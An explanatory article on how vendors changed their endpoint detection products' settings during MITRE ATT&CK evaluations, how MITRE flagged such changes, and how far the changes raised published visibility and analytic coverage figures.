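# Vendor configuration changes during endpoint detection evaluations

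## What is an endpoint detection evaluation, and who sets up the product?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products are programs that organisations install on the endpoints of their networks, which are laptops, desktops and servers. They record activity on those machines, raise alerts about suspected attacks and can block those attacks. An endpoint detection evaluation tests an EDR product against a staged attack. Testers break into a small network of machines that run the product, work through a list of attacker actions and note what the product recorded and reported for each one. The best-known evaluations, which began in 2018, come from MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the United States government.

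MITRE carries out the attack, but the vendor, the company that sells the product, installs it and chooses its settings. Vendors could also change the product after the attack and have MITRE repeat the steps that the product had missed. They then received credit, with a label attached, for whatever the changed product detected. A published result therefore describes a product in one configuration, or sometimes two. Researchers who test an AI agent against a defended network have the same problem, because the agent's success depends partly on how someone configured the defence.

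### What an EDR product does, and which parts have settings

An EDR product has a sensor on each machine, a small program that logs events such as a process starting, a file changing or a user logging in. The sensor sends these events to a central server, where detection rules pick out the suspicious ones. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in security logs, explains that in the monitoring platform Wazuh, a manager program decodes each event, compares it with predefined rules and generates an alert when the event meets a rule's conditions. According to the paper, how well this works depends heavily on which rules exist and how they are configured. *SafeGuard* (2026) notes, in a comparison drawn from the literature, that commercial EDR products add heuristic and behavioural methods to such fixed signatures. Analysts read the alerts and search the recorded events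 in a console, where they can also respond by acting on a machine remotely.

Sensor settings determine which events reach the server. Rule settings determine which rules are active, how many failed logins count as suspicious, and which programs the product ignores. Console settings control what an analyst can see. A blocking setting determines whether the product stops an attack or only reports it.

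An attack can thus be missed because the sensor never collected the event, no rule matched it, or the console didn't display it. Vendors in the 2020 round could address any of these causes by changing data sources, detection logic or display, according to *Your Complete Introductory Guide to Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation Results* by CyCraft, a Taiwanese vendor that took part.

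### The attack and how MITRE records the result

MITRE builds its attacks from ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, an attacker's aims (such as obtaining passwords), from techniques, the ways of achieving them. For each round MITRE chooses one or more real attacker groups, names them in advance and imitates their methods in a logical order. The first round imitated APT3, a Chinese espionage group, and the second imitated APT29, which analysts link to the Russian government. The 2020 round imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. From November 2019 a MITRE subsidiary, MITRE Engenuity, ran the programme, so many of the documents carry that name.

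MITRE divides the attack into sub-steps, each a single small action, and records a result for every one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, count between 109 and 174 of these actions per round over the first four rounds. The result takes the form of a detection category. In the 2022 round there were five for machines on which the product had a sensor:

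- **None:** no data showed that the action had happened.
- **Telemetry:** recorded data showed that the action had happened, without a judgement that it was malicious.
- **General:** the product flagged the action as malicious but gave neither its aim nor its method.
- **Tactic:** the product flagged the action and identified the attacker's aim.
- **Technique:** the product flagged the action and identified both aim and method.

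*The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK*, from Trend Micro, another participating vendor, points out that the "None" category can also cover a detection that fell short of MITRE's criteria. The categories have changed over time. The first round included "enrichment" and "specific behaviour", the APT29 round had a separate category for detections by the vendor's human analysts, and MITRE Engenuity announced that it would remove telemetry as a category for 2024. A detection can carry a modifier, a label that describes how it came about. "Delayed" marks an alert that arrived late, and "configuration change" marks a detection that depends on a change made after the evaluation had started.

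Two measures condense the long list of categories. Visibility is the share of sub-steps for which the product showed at least telemetry. Analytic coverage is the share for which it gave a judgement or context beyond telemetry. Take an invented attack of ten sub-steps:

| Category | Sub-steps | Counts towards visibility | Counts towards analytic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No | No |
| Telemetry | 3 | Yes | No |
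| General | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tactic | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Technique | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Visibility is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 10, or 80 per cent. Analytic coverage is (1 + 1 + 3) / 10, or 50 per cent. If the vendor writes a rule that turns one of the telemetry results into a technique detection, analytic coverage rises to 60 per cent and visibility stays at 80 per cent. If the vendor instead makes the sensor collect the data for one of the two blank sub-steps, and adds no rule, visibility rises to 90 per cent and analytic coverage stays at 50 per cent.

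The gap between visibility and analytic coverage can be much wider in real results. CrowdStrike, a large American vendor, claimed 100 per cent detection coverage across the 20 steps of the Carbanak and FIN7 attack. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps. Shen and colleagues found that the product missed 22 of them and raised no alarm on 88 of the 152 it recorded, which gives a visibility of 87 per cent and an analytic coverage of 37 per cent.

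The totals behind such percentages also vary. Seven of the 29 vendors in that round declined the Linux part of the test, which reduced their total to 162 sub-steps, according to CyCraft. MITRE could also count several detections for one sub-step until 2022, when it began to record only the one with the most context.

### From the call for participation to publication

A round starts with a call for participation. MITRE (2024) issued one on 30 January 2024 for a round on ransomware and on North Korean attacks against macOS, with sign-up open until the end of April and results due in the fourth quarter. Vendors paid for the earlier evaluations, as MITRE (2020) stated when it released the APT29 results. Some also contributed threat intelligence on APT29. MITRE Engenuity (2021) lists Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne among these contributors, and all three had products in that round. In the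 months after a call, each vendor has sole control of its product's settings and knows which attackers MITRE will imitate.

MITRE then opens the test network to the vendor. AttackIQ's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Of Cyber Security Products* (2019) describes the first round's network as a small cloud network with one domain controller (the server that manages logins), one file server and three test machines, on which each vendor installed its own software. By the 2020 round, each vendor received full administrator rights and two identical networks of eight machines, one for the detection test and one for an optional protection test. The vendor configured its product on the machines MITRE supplied.

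One important exception was that MITRE did not let products block anything in the detection test, so vendors had to switch blocking off or reduce it to alerts. Kaspersky's *ATT&CK Evaluation Insights*, a participant's account of the APT29 round, gives two reasons. A product that stops an attack early leaves no evidence of how it would have handled the later stages. The testers would also have had to start again by another route after every block, and carrying out the attack by hand already took three days per product. The instructions for MITRE Engenuity's *CALDERA plugin*, which lets anyone replay the APT29 attack automatically, support this account of the requirement. They tell users to disable all antivirus software if they want to reproduce the original environment. Kaspersky reports that some vendors built a special "inform-only" mode for the test. Customers would have no good reason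 to run a product that way, so the detection test measures what a product can record and recognise, but gives little idea of how far a real attacker would get.

Vendors also had to disclose their starting configuration. According to Kaspersky, vendors in the APT29 round had to report any changes from the product as sold with default settings, and MITRE showed these changes on a dedicated page of its site so that customers could apply them to their own copies. MITRE's site did have such a page for ReaQta, another vendor in that round, though this doesn't show that every vendor's list was complete.

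Next, in the initial run, MITRE's team executes the attack with the vendor's starting configuration in place and records what the product shows for each sub-step. Vendors can then change their settings again. In the APT29 round, according to Kaspersky, a vendor whose product had missed something could get permission to tune it on the third day. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that in 2024 MITRE allowed a day for configuration changes and retests after the detection rounds. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, a vendor's account of the same round, describes it as an optional fourth day on which vendors could redo steps in the hope of a better result.

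OpenText changed the rules in its ArcSight product between the second and third days of its October 2020 evaluation. Its *MITRE ATTACK Evaluations Round 3* offers both rule packages for download. OpenText says the day-three package had minor modifications and caught "a lot more use cases" that the first had missed. It warns that this package also generates more false positives, which are alerts on harmless activity.

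For the protection test, which MITRE first offered in the 2020 round, the vendor instead lets the product block attacks. MITRE records whether the product blocked the attack and how far the attack had got by then. The 2020 version had ten test cases, five for each criminal group. MITRE still barred products from blocking certain actions, such as movement between machines with stolen password hashes. In 2024 the protection test came last, after the day for configuration changes, so vendors already knew how their products had done at detection.

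After the runs, MITRE assigns each detection a category. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* lists three closing stages: processing the results, receiving feedback and publishing. Wolf & Company's *Using the ATT&CK Evaluations to Fill Defensive Gaps* describes a published archive from a related 2022 evaluation of managed security services. It contains e-mails, screenshots, reports for each day of testing and the vendor's configuration changes, which customers could copy. MITRE does not score or rank the results. *EDR und XDR*, from the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, points out that others, usually the vendors themselves, calculate the percentages and rankings that appear in advertisements.

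### Why MITRE let vendors make changes

MITRE let vendors adjust their products after seeing the attack, which fits an evaluation that was not meant to rank them. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the evaluation "a collaborative experience" and says that it is not a competitive analysis. MITRE's website gives three goals: objective insight for users, transparency about what products can really do, and pressure on vendors to improve. Frank Duff, who led the evaluations in 2020, spoke of "working with vendors who want to improve their products". Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, made a similar point in September 2025. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports him saying that the test gives vendors an opportunity to upgrade their products both while they prepare and once they have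 the results.

A retest suits that purpose because it distinguishes a product that could not have recorded an action from one that had the wrong setting, and it gives the vendor a fix to pass on to customers. F-Secure, a Finnish vendor, said in MITRE's 2020 announcement that the evaluation had helped it improve its detection coverage, although a vendor quoted in the tester's own press release was unlikely to be critical. MITRE may also have had a more practical reason to allow retests, since vendors enter voluntarily and a chance to correct a bad first day probably made it easier to sign up. Trifiletti writes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article on MITRE's website, that the programme's success depends on mutual trust with vendors.

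The goals still conflict. A buyer who wants to know what a product can do will care most about the initial run, while a vendor looking for faults to fix gets more from the retest. Many participants also treated the exercise as a contest. In the 2020 announcement, CyCraft's chief executive, Benson Wu, welcomed a place for vendors "to go head-to-head", and MITRE had just added a tool for comparing vendors side by side. The January 2025 version of MITRE's *Citation Policy* forbids participants to write that they "won", "scored" or "dominated", and those who do risk having their results suspended.

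*Initial Thoughts From Round 2 Of MITRE's Enterprise ATT&CK Evaluation*, published by Forrester, a research firm that advises buyers, assumes that vendors tuned their products before the test and treats this as unavoidable. But its scoring excludes detections that depended on a later configuration change.

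## What counts as a configuration change, and how is it flagged?

MITRE ran the Carbanak and FIN7 round in 2020 and published the results in 2021. If a detection depended on a change made during the evaluation, MITRE labeled it with both the configuration change modifier and the type of change. The three types covered changes to what the product displayed, how it processed its data, and what it collected. MITRE kept the scheme for the 2022 round. The definitions and examples below come from MITRE's category text, as reproduced by NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company.

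| Type | What the vendor alters | MITRE's example |
|---|---|---|
| User interface ("UX") | The display of data that the product had already collected | The product records the creation of a user account but does not show it by default. The vendor changes a server setting so that it appears. |
| Detection logic | The rules that process the data | The vendor writes a new rule, enables an existing one or changes a sensitivity, such as a blacklist, so that the product reacts during a retest. |
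| Data sources | What the sensor collects | The vendor reconfigures the sensor to monitor file activity. |

Some of these types are better evidence about a product than others. In the account-creation example, the sensor had recorded the event during the initial run and the server had stored it, but the console did not display it. A user interface change therefore shows that the product already had the data, although an analyst relying on the default console would still have missed the event.

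A data source change shows that the sensor can record an event it had not been recording. The same label covers changes that require different amounts of work, and a change's value to a customer depends on that work. MITRE's *HanSight Configuration*, a page on which one vendor described its set-up for the APT29 round, says the vendor could adjust the data from the endpoints by editing a configuration file. VMware, an American vendor in the 2022 round, notes that such a change can also mean new code in the sensor. A customer could copy the edited file in minutes but would have to wait for the vendor to release the new code.

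VMware claims that customers cannot make any of these configuration changes themselves and would have to file a support ticket in the middle of an attack. VMware made no configuration changes in that round and was advertising the fact. Its claim is too broad, since OpenText lets anyone download its altered ArcSight rules.

A detection logic change is the weakest evidence, because the vendor writes or adjusts the rule after watching the attack. In *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, John Jiang, a researcher at the vendor CyCraft, drily describes how the product misses a step, the vendor learns what method the attacker used and asks for another attack, and "suddenly, there was a new detection".

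The "configuration change" label applies when a vendor enables a rule that it wrote before the test but had left switched off, and the retest then shows that its engineers had anticipated the behaviour. The label also applies when the vendor writes a new rule overnight, but the retest may then show only that someone can write a rule for an attack they have already seen.

Such a rule can be very narrow. *Everybody Wins in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (House and Delany, 2021) describes a sub-step of the vendor FireEye's test in which MITRE's team ran Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, under the file name samcat.exe. Suppose a vendor wrote a rule that raised a "credential dumping" alert for any program called samcat.exe. The rule would succeed in the retest but fail if an attacker chose another name. MITRE's definition of a technique detection requires the alert to connect a description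 of the method with the action under test, but it does not require the rule to work against any variation of that action. Kaspersky points out that attackers can carry out every technique in many ways and that a product may recognise only some of them.

### One missed sub-step, from the initial run to publication

House and Delany describe another sub-step, 3.B.5, in which a PowerShell script decrypted and unpacked malicious code from the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. PowerShell is a scripting tool that comes with Windows. A product's sensor might log every start of PowerShell but not the text of the scripts.

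MITRE's team executes the script during the initial run, and the console shows that PowerShell started. MITRE sets a detection criterion for each sub-step and wants evidence that the behaviour happened, not just that it may have. The start of PowerShell is probably not enough, since administrators use it all day for harmless work, so the result is "None".

The vendor's staff notice the gap and ask for a retest, but accounts differ on when they can ask. Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin*, a participant's guide to the 2023 round, puts one attack scenario on each of the first two days, missed steps and configuration changes on the third, and the protection test on the fourth. VMware claims that a vendor can ask at any point during testing. Kaspersky's and OpenText's accounts fit Cynet's timetable better, since both place the changes after the second day.

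In the example, the vendor turns on script block logging, a Windows feature that records the text of PowerShell scripts as they run. OpenText lists this feature among the settings for its own evaluation. The vendor also writes a rule that detects the unpacking commands. MITRE's team then runs the script again. The sensor logs the text, and the rule matches it and triggers an alert identifying the attacker's method.

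MITRE classifies this alert as it would one from the initial run, so the result is a technique detection. It then adds the configuration change modifier, with labels for the type of change. If the vendor had turned on the logging without writing a rule, the result would have been telemetry, with a "data sources" label.

MITRE publishes the detection together with its modifier, but the modifier does not affect its summary figures. Shen and colleagues point out that a product whose every alarm depended on a configuration change would score the same as one that needed none. In the example, visibility and analytic coverage each rise by one sub-step, as if the product had detected the script the first time.

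In its general account of the process, MITRE Engenuity lists access to the environment, deployment of the product and the evaluation itself under the heading "Execute", but no stage for changes or retests. Neither that list nor the category text limits the number of attempts or specifies how much of the attack MITRE repeats. VMware writes of repeating the portion that the product had missed, whereas Cynet writes that vendors can retest the entire attack sequence.

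If MITRE repeats only the missed sub-steps, nobody learns whether the altered product would still have detected all the others. The published total then combines detections by the starting and altered configurations, and no single configuration has produced that total in any run.

### What becomes of the original result

MITRE attaches no notes, screenshots or modifiers to a "None" in this scheme. When a retest produces a detection, the reader sees that detection with its flag and has to infer the earlier miss. A failed retest leaves the result at "None", so the reader cannot tell that the vendor changed the product and still missed the step. Any count of configuration changes in the results therefore includes only the successful ones.

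Vendors could also change their configuration to improve a result that was not a miss. In one of MITRE's examples for the APT29 round, a vendor switches on a setting that labels certain commands "Discovery", which changes a telemetry result into a tactic detection. MITRE classed this as a change to detection, not to the display, although the visible difference was the added label.

Whether the reader can still find the original telemetry depends on how many detections MITRE keeps for each sub-step. It could keep several in the 2020 round, but only the richest from 2022. Applied strictly, the two practices would give these records:

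| Initial run | Retest | Record if MITRE keeps every detection | Record if MITRE keeps only the richest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Technique | Technique (flagged) | Technique (flagged) |
| Telemetry | Technique | Telemetry; technique (flagged) | Technique (flagged) |
| General | Technique | General; technique (flagged) | Technique (flagged) |
| None | None | None | None |

With the fuller record, a reader can reconstruct the initial run by removing every flagged detection and taking the best remaining one. This assumes MITRE kept the earlier detection, which its category text allows but does not require.

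The same method can make the initial run look worse than it was when it is applied to the shorter record. In the previous section's invented attack of ten sub-steps, a new rule turned one telemetry result into a technique detection. Deleting that flagged detection returns analytic coverage to the correct 50 per cent, but wrongly lowers visibility from 80 to 70 per cent, because the record no longer includes the original telemetry. If the rule had improved a general detection instead, the calculated analytic coverage would be too low as well.

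The type of change partly indicates what the product recorded in the initial run. A "data sources" label suggests that the product recorded nothing useful, while a "detection logic" label often means that it already had the telemetry. Neither inference is certain for any one sub-step.

### How a delayed detection differs

Readers can confuse configuration changes with delayed detections, partly because analysts tend to combine them. Jiang ranks vendors in the 2020 round by their total for the two. Shen and colleagues calculate a "quality" score, the share of visible sub-steps with neither modifier.

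"Delayed" means that the product detected the action late, but without a configuration change or a repeat of the attack. MITRE's example is a machine-learning system that reports password theft after the normal period for taking in data has passed. The label doesn't cover the short lag that is normal when data travels from a sensor to a console, or connection faults unrelated to the product. Kaspersky mentions a specified period that counted as real time, but MITRE's text gives no number of minutes.

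Shen and colleagues treat the two modifiers alike because, they argue, both relate to manual adjustment or analysis. That reasoning fits the APT29 round, in which MITRE had a "manual" subtype for delays caused by human analysts. It fits the 2020 round less well, because MITRE's definition and example of a delay in that round both concern additional processing by the product.

The two modifiers affect customers differently. A delayed detection requires no effort from the customer, but it has to arrive in time to be useful. Cynet argues that delayed alerts amount to no alerts, using the example of ransomware that encrypts a machine before the alert appears. That holds for an attack that finishes in minutes, but an alert that comes two hours late is still useful against an intruder who stays for weeks. A detection that depends on a configuration change will not arrive unless someone makes the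 same change to the customer's product. A detection can carry both modifiers, for example when a vendor adds a rule that relies on slow processing.

### What a reader cannot learn from the flag

The modifier depends entirely on when the vendor makes the change. A detection that relies on script logging is flagged if the vendor turned logging on two days into the test, but not if the vendor turned on the same setting a week before the initial run.

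Vendors had plenty of time for such pre-test tuning. MITRE Engenuity announced the two criminal groups on 20 February 2020, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Engenuity to Evaluate Cybersecurity Products Based on Carbanak and FIN7 Groups* (2020), and OpenText's test took place in October. For that test, OpenText cut the period in ArcSight's suppression list from the default of 24 hours to one minute. Such a list presumably holds back repeated alerts, so the shorter period would let more of them through. Another vendor, Elastic, used a combination of free tools instead of its own EDR sensor. Jiang found this on Elastic's configuration page and remarks that it does not appear in the result data.

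Vendors and MITRE disagree about how much the advance notice helps. VMware calls the exercise "essentially an open book evaluation". Kaspersky sees no serious advantage in knowing the group's name, because the testers can imitate the group in so many ways. In Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, which covers a later round, MITRE engineer Lex Crumpton says vendors have a document on techniques and scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will pick from it.

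Crumpton's point helps explain why MITRE flags only the later changes. Before the test, a vendor has to prepare for a range of possible actions, but after the initial run it knows the exact commands. However, broad preparation can be as unrealistic as a narrow rule, and MITRE does not flag the detections that result from it.

The number of flags is a poor guide to how heavily a vendor tuned its product. *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, a guide for analysts from the vendor Exabeam, advises readers to treat frequent configuration changes as a sign of a "MITRE Mode" built for the laboratory. But a vendor that had finished building such a mode before the test would need few changes or none, while one that arrived with default settings might need dozens.

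Readers have to look for pre-test tuning in the configuration pages, which depend on what the vendors supply. VMware complains that at least one vendor in the 2022 round had not submitted its details when the results came out. A list of components is also not enough to reproduce a result, because a component's behavior can depend on how it was tuned. MITRE's *Bitdefender Configuration*, from the APT29 round, for example, includes "tunable machine learning" among the product's layers of protection.

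Many EDR products rely on vendor-run servers, through which the vendor can automatically update rules or machine-learning models for all its customers at once. MITRE's definition refers to any change of configuration since the start of the evaluation, but it does not specify whether these routine updates count or how MITRE's team would notice one.

A product's results can improve on a retest even when nobody changes anything. FireEye's product sent unfamiliar programs to a cloud service for analysis and raised an alert if the service judged them malicious. By the time of a retest, a service like this may already have analysed the attacker's files from the initial run. MITRE doesn't specify in its category text whether the testers prepare fresh files or rebuild the machines before repeating a step.

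The protection test had no flag for configuration changes in the 2020 scheme. Its only modifier was "user consent", for attacks the product blocked after asking the user. MITRE gave vendors a separate network for this test, and its category text doesn't specify whether they could copy over a rule they had written after the detection runs. They probably could in 2024, since CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, which includes an interview with the head of the programme, describes the day for changes as a chance to improve both detection and protection.

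A reader also cannot tell from the flag how many harmless events a new rule would catch. Jiang notes that the 2020 round did not account for false positives, and Forrester reports that MITRE began tracking them only in 2024. According to Kaspersky, the machines in the APT29 round had no ordinary activity, so even a rule that reacted to everything would have looked accurate.

House and Delany give an example from their own company, FireEye, which set its Logon Tracker module to raise an alert at every successful login with a domain account, the kind employees use to log in across a company's network. The module produced six analytic detections for the use of such accounts. They add that no product would have this setting in real use, and suggest narrower rules, such as an alert when an administrator's account logs in to an ordinary user's workstation. In a company with a thousand employees,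 FireEye's test setting would produce about a thousand alerts every morning. The six detections carried no modifier if FireEye chose the setting before the initial run, and the label "detection logic" if it chose the setting afterwards. A carefully written rule added afterwards would have received the same label.

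## How much did configuration changes raise the published results?

The fullest count covers the 2020 round, in which about 9 per cent of all detections depended on a configuration change. Five of the 29 vendors made no changes, while one had 88 detections flagged for configuration changes in an attack of 174 sub-steps.

A configuration change raises visibility only where the product had shown nothing in the initial run, and raises analytic coverage only where it had shown nothing better than telemetry. A vendor can therefore have a large share of its detections flagged as configuration changes and gain little on either measure. Most of the published figures also come from vendors, who chose whether to count detections, sub-steps, or the 16 to 20 larger steps into which MITRE groups the sub-steps.

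### APT29: one sub-step for Trend Micro

Trend Micro published its result in the APT29 round both ways. It reports detecting 91.79 per cent of the attack overall and 91.04 per cent without configuration changes. The attack had 134 sub-steps, so these percentages correspond to whole numbers:

- **With changes:** 123 / 134 = 91.79 per cent
- **Without changes:** 122 / 134 = 91.04 per cent

Configuration changes added one sub-step to the product's visibility. Without the detections made by human analysts, Trend Micro's total falls to 115 sub-steps, or 85.82 per cent. Trend Micro took that figure from a spreadsheet by Josh Zelonis, then an analyst at Forrester, and argues that the subtraction is too harsh because of double counting. Even so, the analysts added far more than the configuration changes. Without analysts' detections, all 21 products averaged 66.63 per cent, or about 89 sub-steps,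 so one sub-step was also small compared with the differences between vendors.

Trend Micro gives no such pair of figures for analytic coverage, which may have risen by more if changes improved on telemetry.

Kaplinska (2020), in *A deeper dive into the APT29 MITRE ATT&CK evaluation*, a post on Microsoft's own blog, writes that Microsoft was one of only three vendors with neither configuration changes nor delayed detections. If she is right, the other 18 had at least one of the two. Trend Micro was among those 18, which illustrates why the number of vendors making changes is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

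### Carbanak and FIN7: 9 per cent of detections

Jiang counted each vendor's changes in the 2020 round. Of the 29 vendors, 24 made between 4 and 88 changes, with an average of 28 each. By his count, changes accounted for 9 per cent of all detections.

The result data support Jiang. 28 changes for each of 24 vendors comes to 672, which is 9.1 per cent of the 7,350 detections that Shen and colleagues count in the round. The close match also suggests that by "configuration changes" he means flagged detections, not alterations to settings. A vendor that switched on one data source and gained ten detections from it would then count as having made ten changes.

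The true share may be slightly higher, because the 2020 total of 7,350 detections probably includes some blank results. Shen and colleagues list 3,098 detections for the 2022 round, when MITRE recorded only one result per sub-step. Twenty-two vendors took the full test of 109 sub-steps and eight took only the 90 on Windows, so there were 3,118 possible results. If all 3,098 were detections, the products missed almost nothing, but the same paper puts the median vendor's visibility at around 85 per cent. If the 2020 total includes blanks in the same way, about 950 of the 7,350 were not detections, and the share that depended on changes was between 10 and 11 per cent.

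Jiang also divided the changed detections by category. The last column applies his percentages to the estimated total of 672.

| Category after the change | Share of changed detections | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 17.6% | 118 |
| General | 9.6% | 65 |
| Tactic | 4.9% | 33 |
| Technique | 67.9% | 456 |

More than four-fifths of the changed detections therefore counted towards analytic coverage. ESET, a Slovak vendor, says that when its product showed a sub-step without flagging it, the company wrote a new detection. The detection then worked in a rerun, and MITRE added the configuration change label. Such a change raises analytic coverage by one sub-step and leaves visibility unchanged. ESET also says it had not yet decided whether to include these detections in a future version of the product, since they would first have to prove useful on real-world data.

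The changed detections were probably richer in detail than the rest. Shen and colleagues measure detail with a "confidence" score, which gives a technique detection four points, a tactic detection three, a general detection two and telemetry one, and then divides the average by four. Jiang's percentages produce a score of 81 per cent:

(4 × 0.679 + 3 × 0.049 + 2 × 0.096 + 1 × 0.176) / 4 = 0.81

The median score across attack techniques in that round was 72 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the 72 per cent already includes the changed detections and is a median across techniques instead of an average across detections. But a difference in this direction is to be expected, because a vendor that writes a rule after the attack knows which aim and method the alert has to identify.

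### Why 88 changed detections need not mean 88 sub-steps

In 2020, MITRE could record several detections for one sub-step. For the PowerShell script described earlier, it could have recorded and flagged both telemetry and a technique detection. If all 88 flagged detections came in such pairs, they would cover only 44 sub-steps. Across the round, MITRE recorded about 1.5 results for every sub-step a vendor attempted.

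Some of those sub-steps may also have had an unflagged detection from the initial run. If the product had already raised a general alert, a later technique detection would add detail without increasing visibility or analytic coverage.

The counts do set an upper limit on the effect. If every changed detection had a sub-step to itself, and the product had shown nothing there before, the gain in visibility for a vendor that took the full test would be:

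| Changed detections | Largest possible gain in visibility |
|---|---|
| 4 (fewest among vendors that made changes) | 2 percentage points |
| 28 (average among vendors that made changes) | 16 percentage points |
| 88 (most) | 51 percentage points |

Configuration changes raised visibility by at most about 14 points and analytic coverage by at most about 11, averaged over all 29 vendors, including the five that made no changes. The real gain in visibility was probably well below 14 points, because vendors used many of their changes to improve on telemetry they already had.

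### How changes and delays affected the quality scores

Among researchers outside the industry, Shen and colleagues provide the main analysis of modifiers. Their quality score is the share of visible sub-steps with neither modifier. In the 2020 round, OpenText and Deep Instinct had the lowest scores, at around 60 per cent, while SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft scored close to 100. Jiang works for CyCraft, so he had an interest in drawing attention to other vendors' changes, but Shen and colleagues also found that CyCraft needed few.

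A product that showed 139 of the 174 sub-steps (80 per cent visibility) and had a quality score of 60 per cent would have about 83 sub-steps with neither modifier, or 48 per cent of the attack. That would be the lowest plausible figure for the initial run. The actual figure would probably be higher, because some of the other 56 sub-steps would have only a delayed detection, which the product made in its starting configuration. Others might have prompt telemetry from the initial run alongside a flagged technique detection.

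The scores also differ by attack technique. The lowest, 54.2 per cent, was for stealing credentials from password stores, which in this attack meant using a malicious tool to read the passwords saved in the Chrome browser. Two other techniques, communication between processes and collecting data from the local machine, also scored below 60 per cent. Shen and colleagues explain that detection policies for these behaviours have to fit the local environment. They also suspect that the products failed to connect events. For example, reading a browser's saved passwords may not look very suspicious, but it does if the program reading them is an unknown tool that someone has just downloaded.

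They conclude that products with high scores work in different environments without much human intervention. The data can't establish that, because tuning done before the test carries no modifier. Their finding that quality scores rose from round to round has the same weakness, since vendors may have built better products or learned to finish their tuning earlier.

Changes also complicate comparisons between rounds. Shen and colleagues report that average analytic coverage of visible sub-steps, which leaves out those a product missed entirely, rose from 69.8 per cent in 2020 to 85.5 per cent in 2022. Both figures include changed detections. Changes could account for as much as 14 points of the 2020 average, which is not much less than the 16-point rise between the rounds.

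### Wizard Spider and Sandworm: two vendors remove the changes

The 2022 round imitated the criminal group Wizard Spider and the Russian military group Sandworm. MITRE now kept only the most detailed detection for each sub-step, so deleting the detections flagged as configuration changes would understate the results of the initial run.

Malwarebytes (2022), a vendor that took part, used a method that partly avoids this. It downgraded technique detections to telemetry if they depended on a change to the display or the rules, and discarded telemetry that depended on a new data source. It also removed delayed detections and published its program so that others could repeat the calculation.

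In the invented attack of ten sub-steps from the first section, a new rule turned one telemetry result into a technique detection. Malwarebytes' method correctly returns analytic coverage to 50 per cent and keeps visibility at 80 per cent. The method gives too much credit when the vendor changed the display. In MITRE's example of a new user account, the console had shown nothing by default, so the initial result was presumably "None", but the method would credit the product with telemetry. It gives too little credit when a new rule improved a general alert, because it counts that alert as telemetry too.

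Malwarebytes reports that removing changes and delays altered the visibility results "not so slightly". It then grouped vendors by their analytic coverage without changes and their results in the protection test. Cybereason, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks and Malwarebytes itself reached at least 90 per cent on both, so configuration changes can have added at most 10 points to their analytic coverage. The thresholds for the second and third groups were 80 and 40 per cent, so changes could have added more to the coverage of vendors in those groups.

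VMware advertised a round without configuration changes, but by Malwarebytes' count its analytic coverage was between 40 and 80 per cent, and it reached the second group only because of its blocking results. A vendor can make no changes because its product missed little or because it accepted the misses.

Malwarebytes had a reason to prefer this count, since it says it needed no changes to trigger its good detections. It also took only the Windows part of the test, so its percentages are out of 90 sub-steps instead of 109.

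Palo Alto Networks' *Exploring Protection Tests in MITRE Round 4* (2022) also removes the changes, but it plots only technique detections, so a general alert from the initial run counts the same as a miss. This favours vendors whose alerts name the attacker's method, and the results differ from those in a chart of visibility even though both exclude changes.

The same article shows how much the protection results depend on the unit counted. MITRE passed a product on a test if it blocked any one of the sub-steps that were open to blocking. The longest test had 21 sub-steps, 19 of them blockable. CrowdStrike's product stopped the attack at the seventh, after the testers had installed a backdoor and set it to start automatically. CrowdStrike passed that test and could claim 100 per cent across all nine tests, although its product had let four blockable sub-steps through in this one. Palo Alto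 Networks, whose product blocked the first of those four, prefers to count sub-steps, which favours its product.

### Results before and after changes from 2023 to 2025

In the three later rounds, vendors usually advertised one figure, from either before or after their changes. These are some of their claims:

| Round | Vendor | Claimed result | Unit | Includes changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cynet | 143 of 143 | Sub-steps | No |
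| 2023 | Malwarebytes | 19 of 19 | Steps | No |
| 2025 | Cybereason | 90 of 90 | Sub-steps | No |
| 2025 | Sophos | 90 of 90 | Sub-steps | Yes |
| 2025 | Trend Micro | 100% analytic coverage | Major steps | Yes |

The 2023 round imitated Turla, a Russian espionage group. Cynet's *How To Interpret the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK® Evaluations* argues that results before changes are more realistic, because a company under attack cannot reconfigure its product after a miss and try again. Cynet claims that its product gave analytic detections for all 143 sub-steps without changes. Sophos, a British vendor, reports a total of 141 visible sub-steps and 140 with analytic coverage. These totals alone do not show whether Sophos's product did well in the initial run or did badly and improved in the retest.

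Malwarebytes' *2023 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluation results* claims alerts on all 19 steps with no configuration changes. This does not necessarily equal Cynet's result because, as Cynet explains, a step counts as detected if the product detected any one of its sub-steps. A product could reach 19 of 19 by detecting 19 of the 143 sub-steps, or 13 per cent. Cynet mentions a vendor that advertised 100 per cent detection with a visibility of 67 per cent. Counting steps instead of sub-steps raised that vendor's advertised figure by 33 points, more than configuration changes could have added for an average vendor in 2020.

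From 2024, vendors refer to a separate run for the altered product. ESET labels one of its 2024 screenshots as coming from the "config change run" of the North Korean attack, and says participants in the 2025 round could alter their products after the first run. With two runs, readers no longer have to guess the initial result from the flags.

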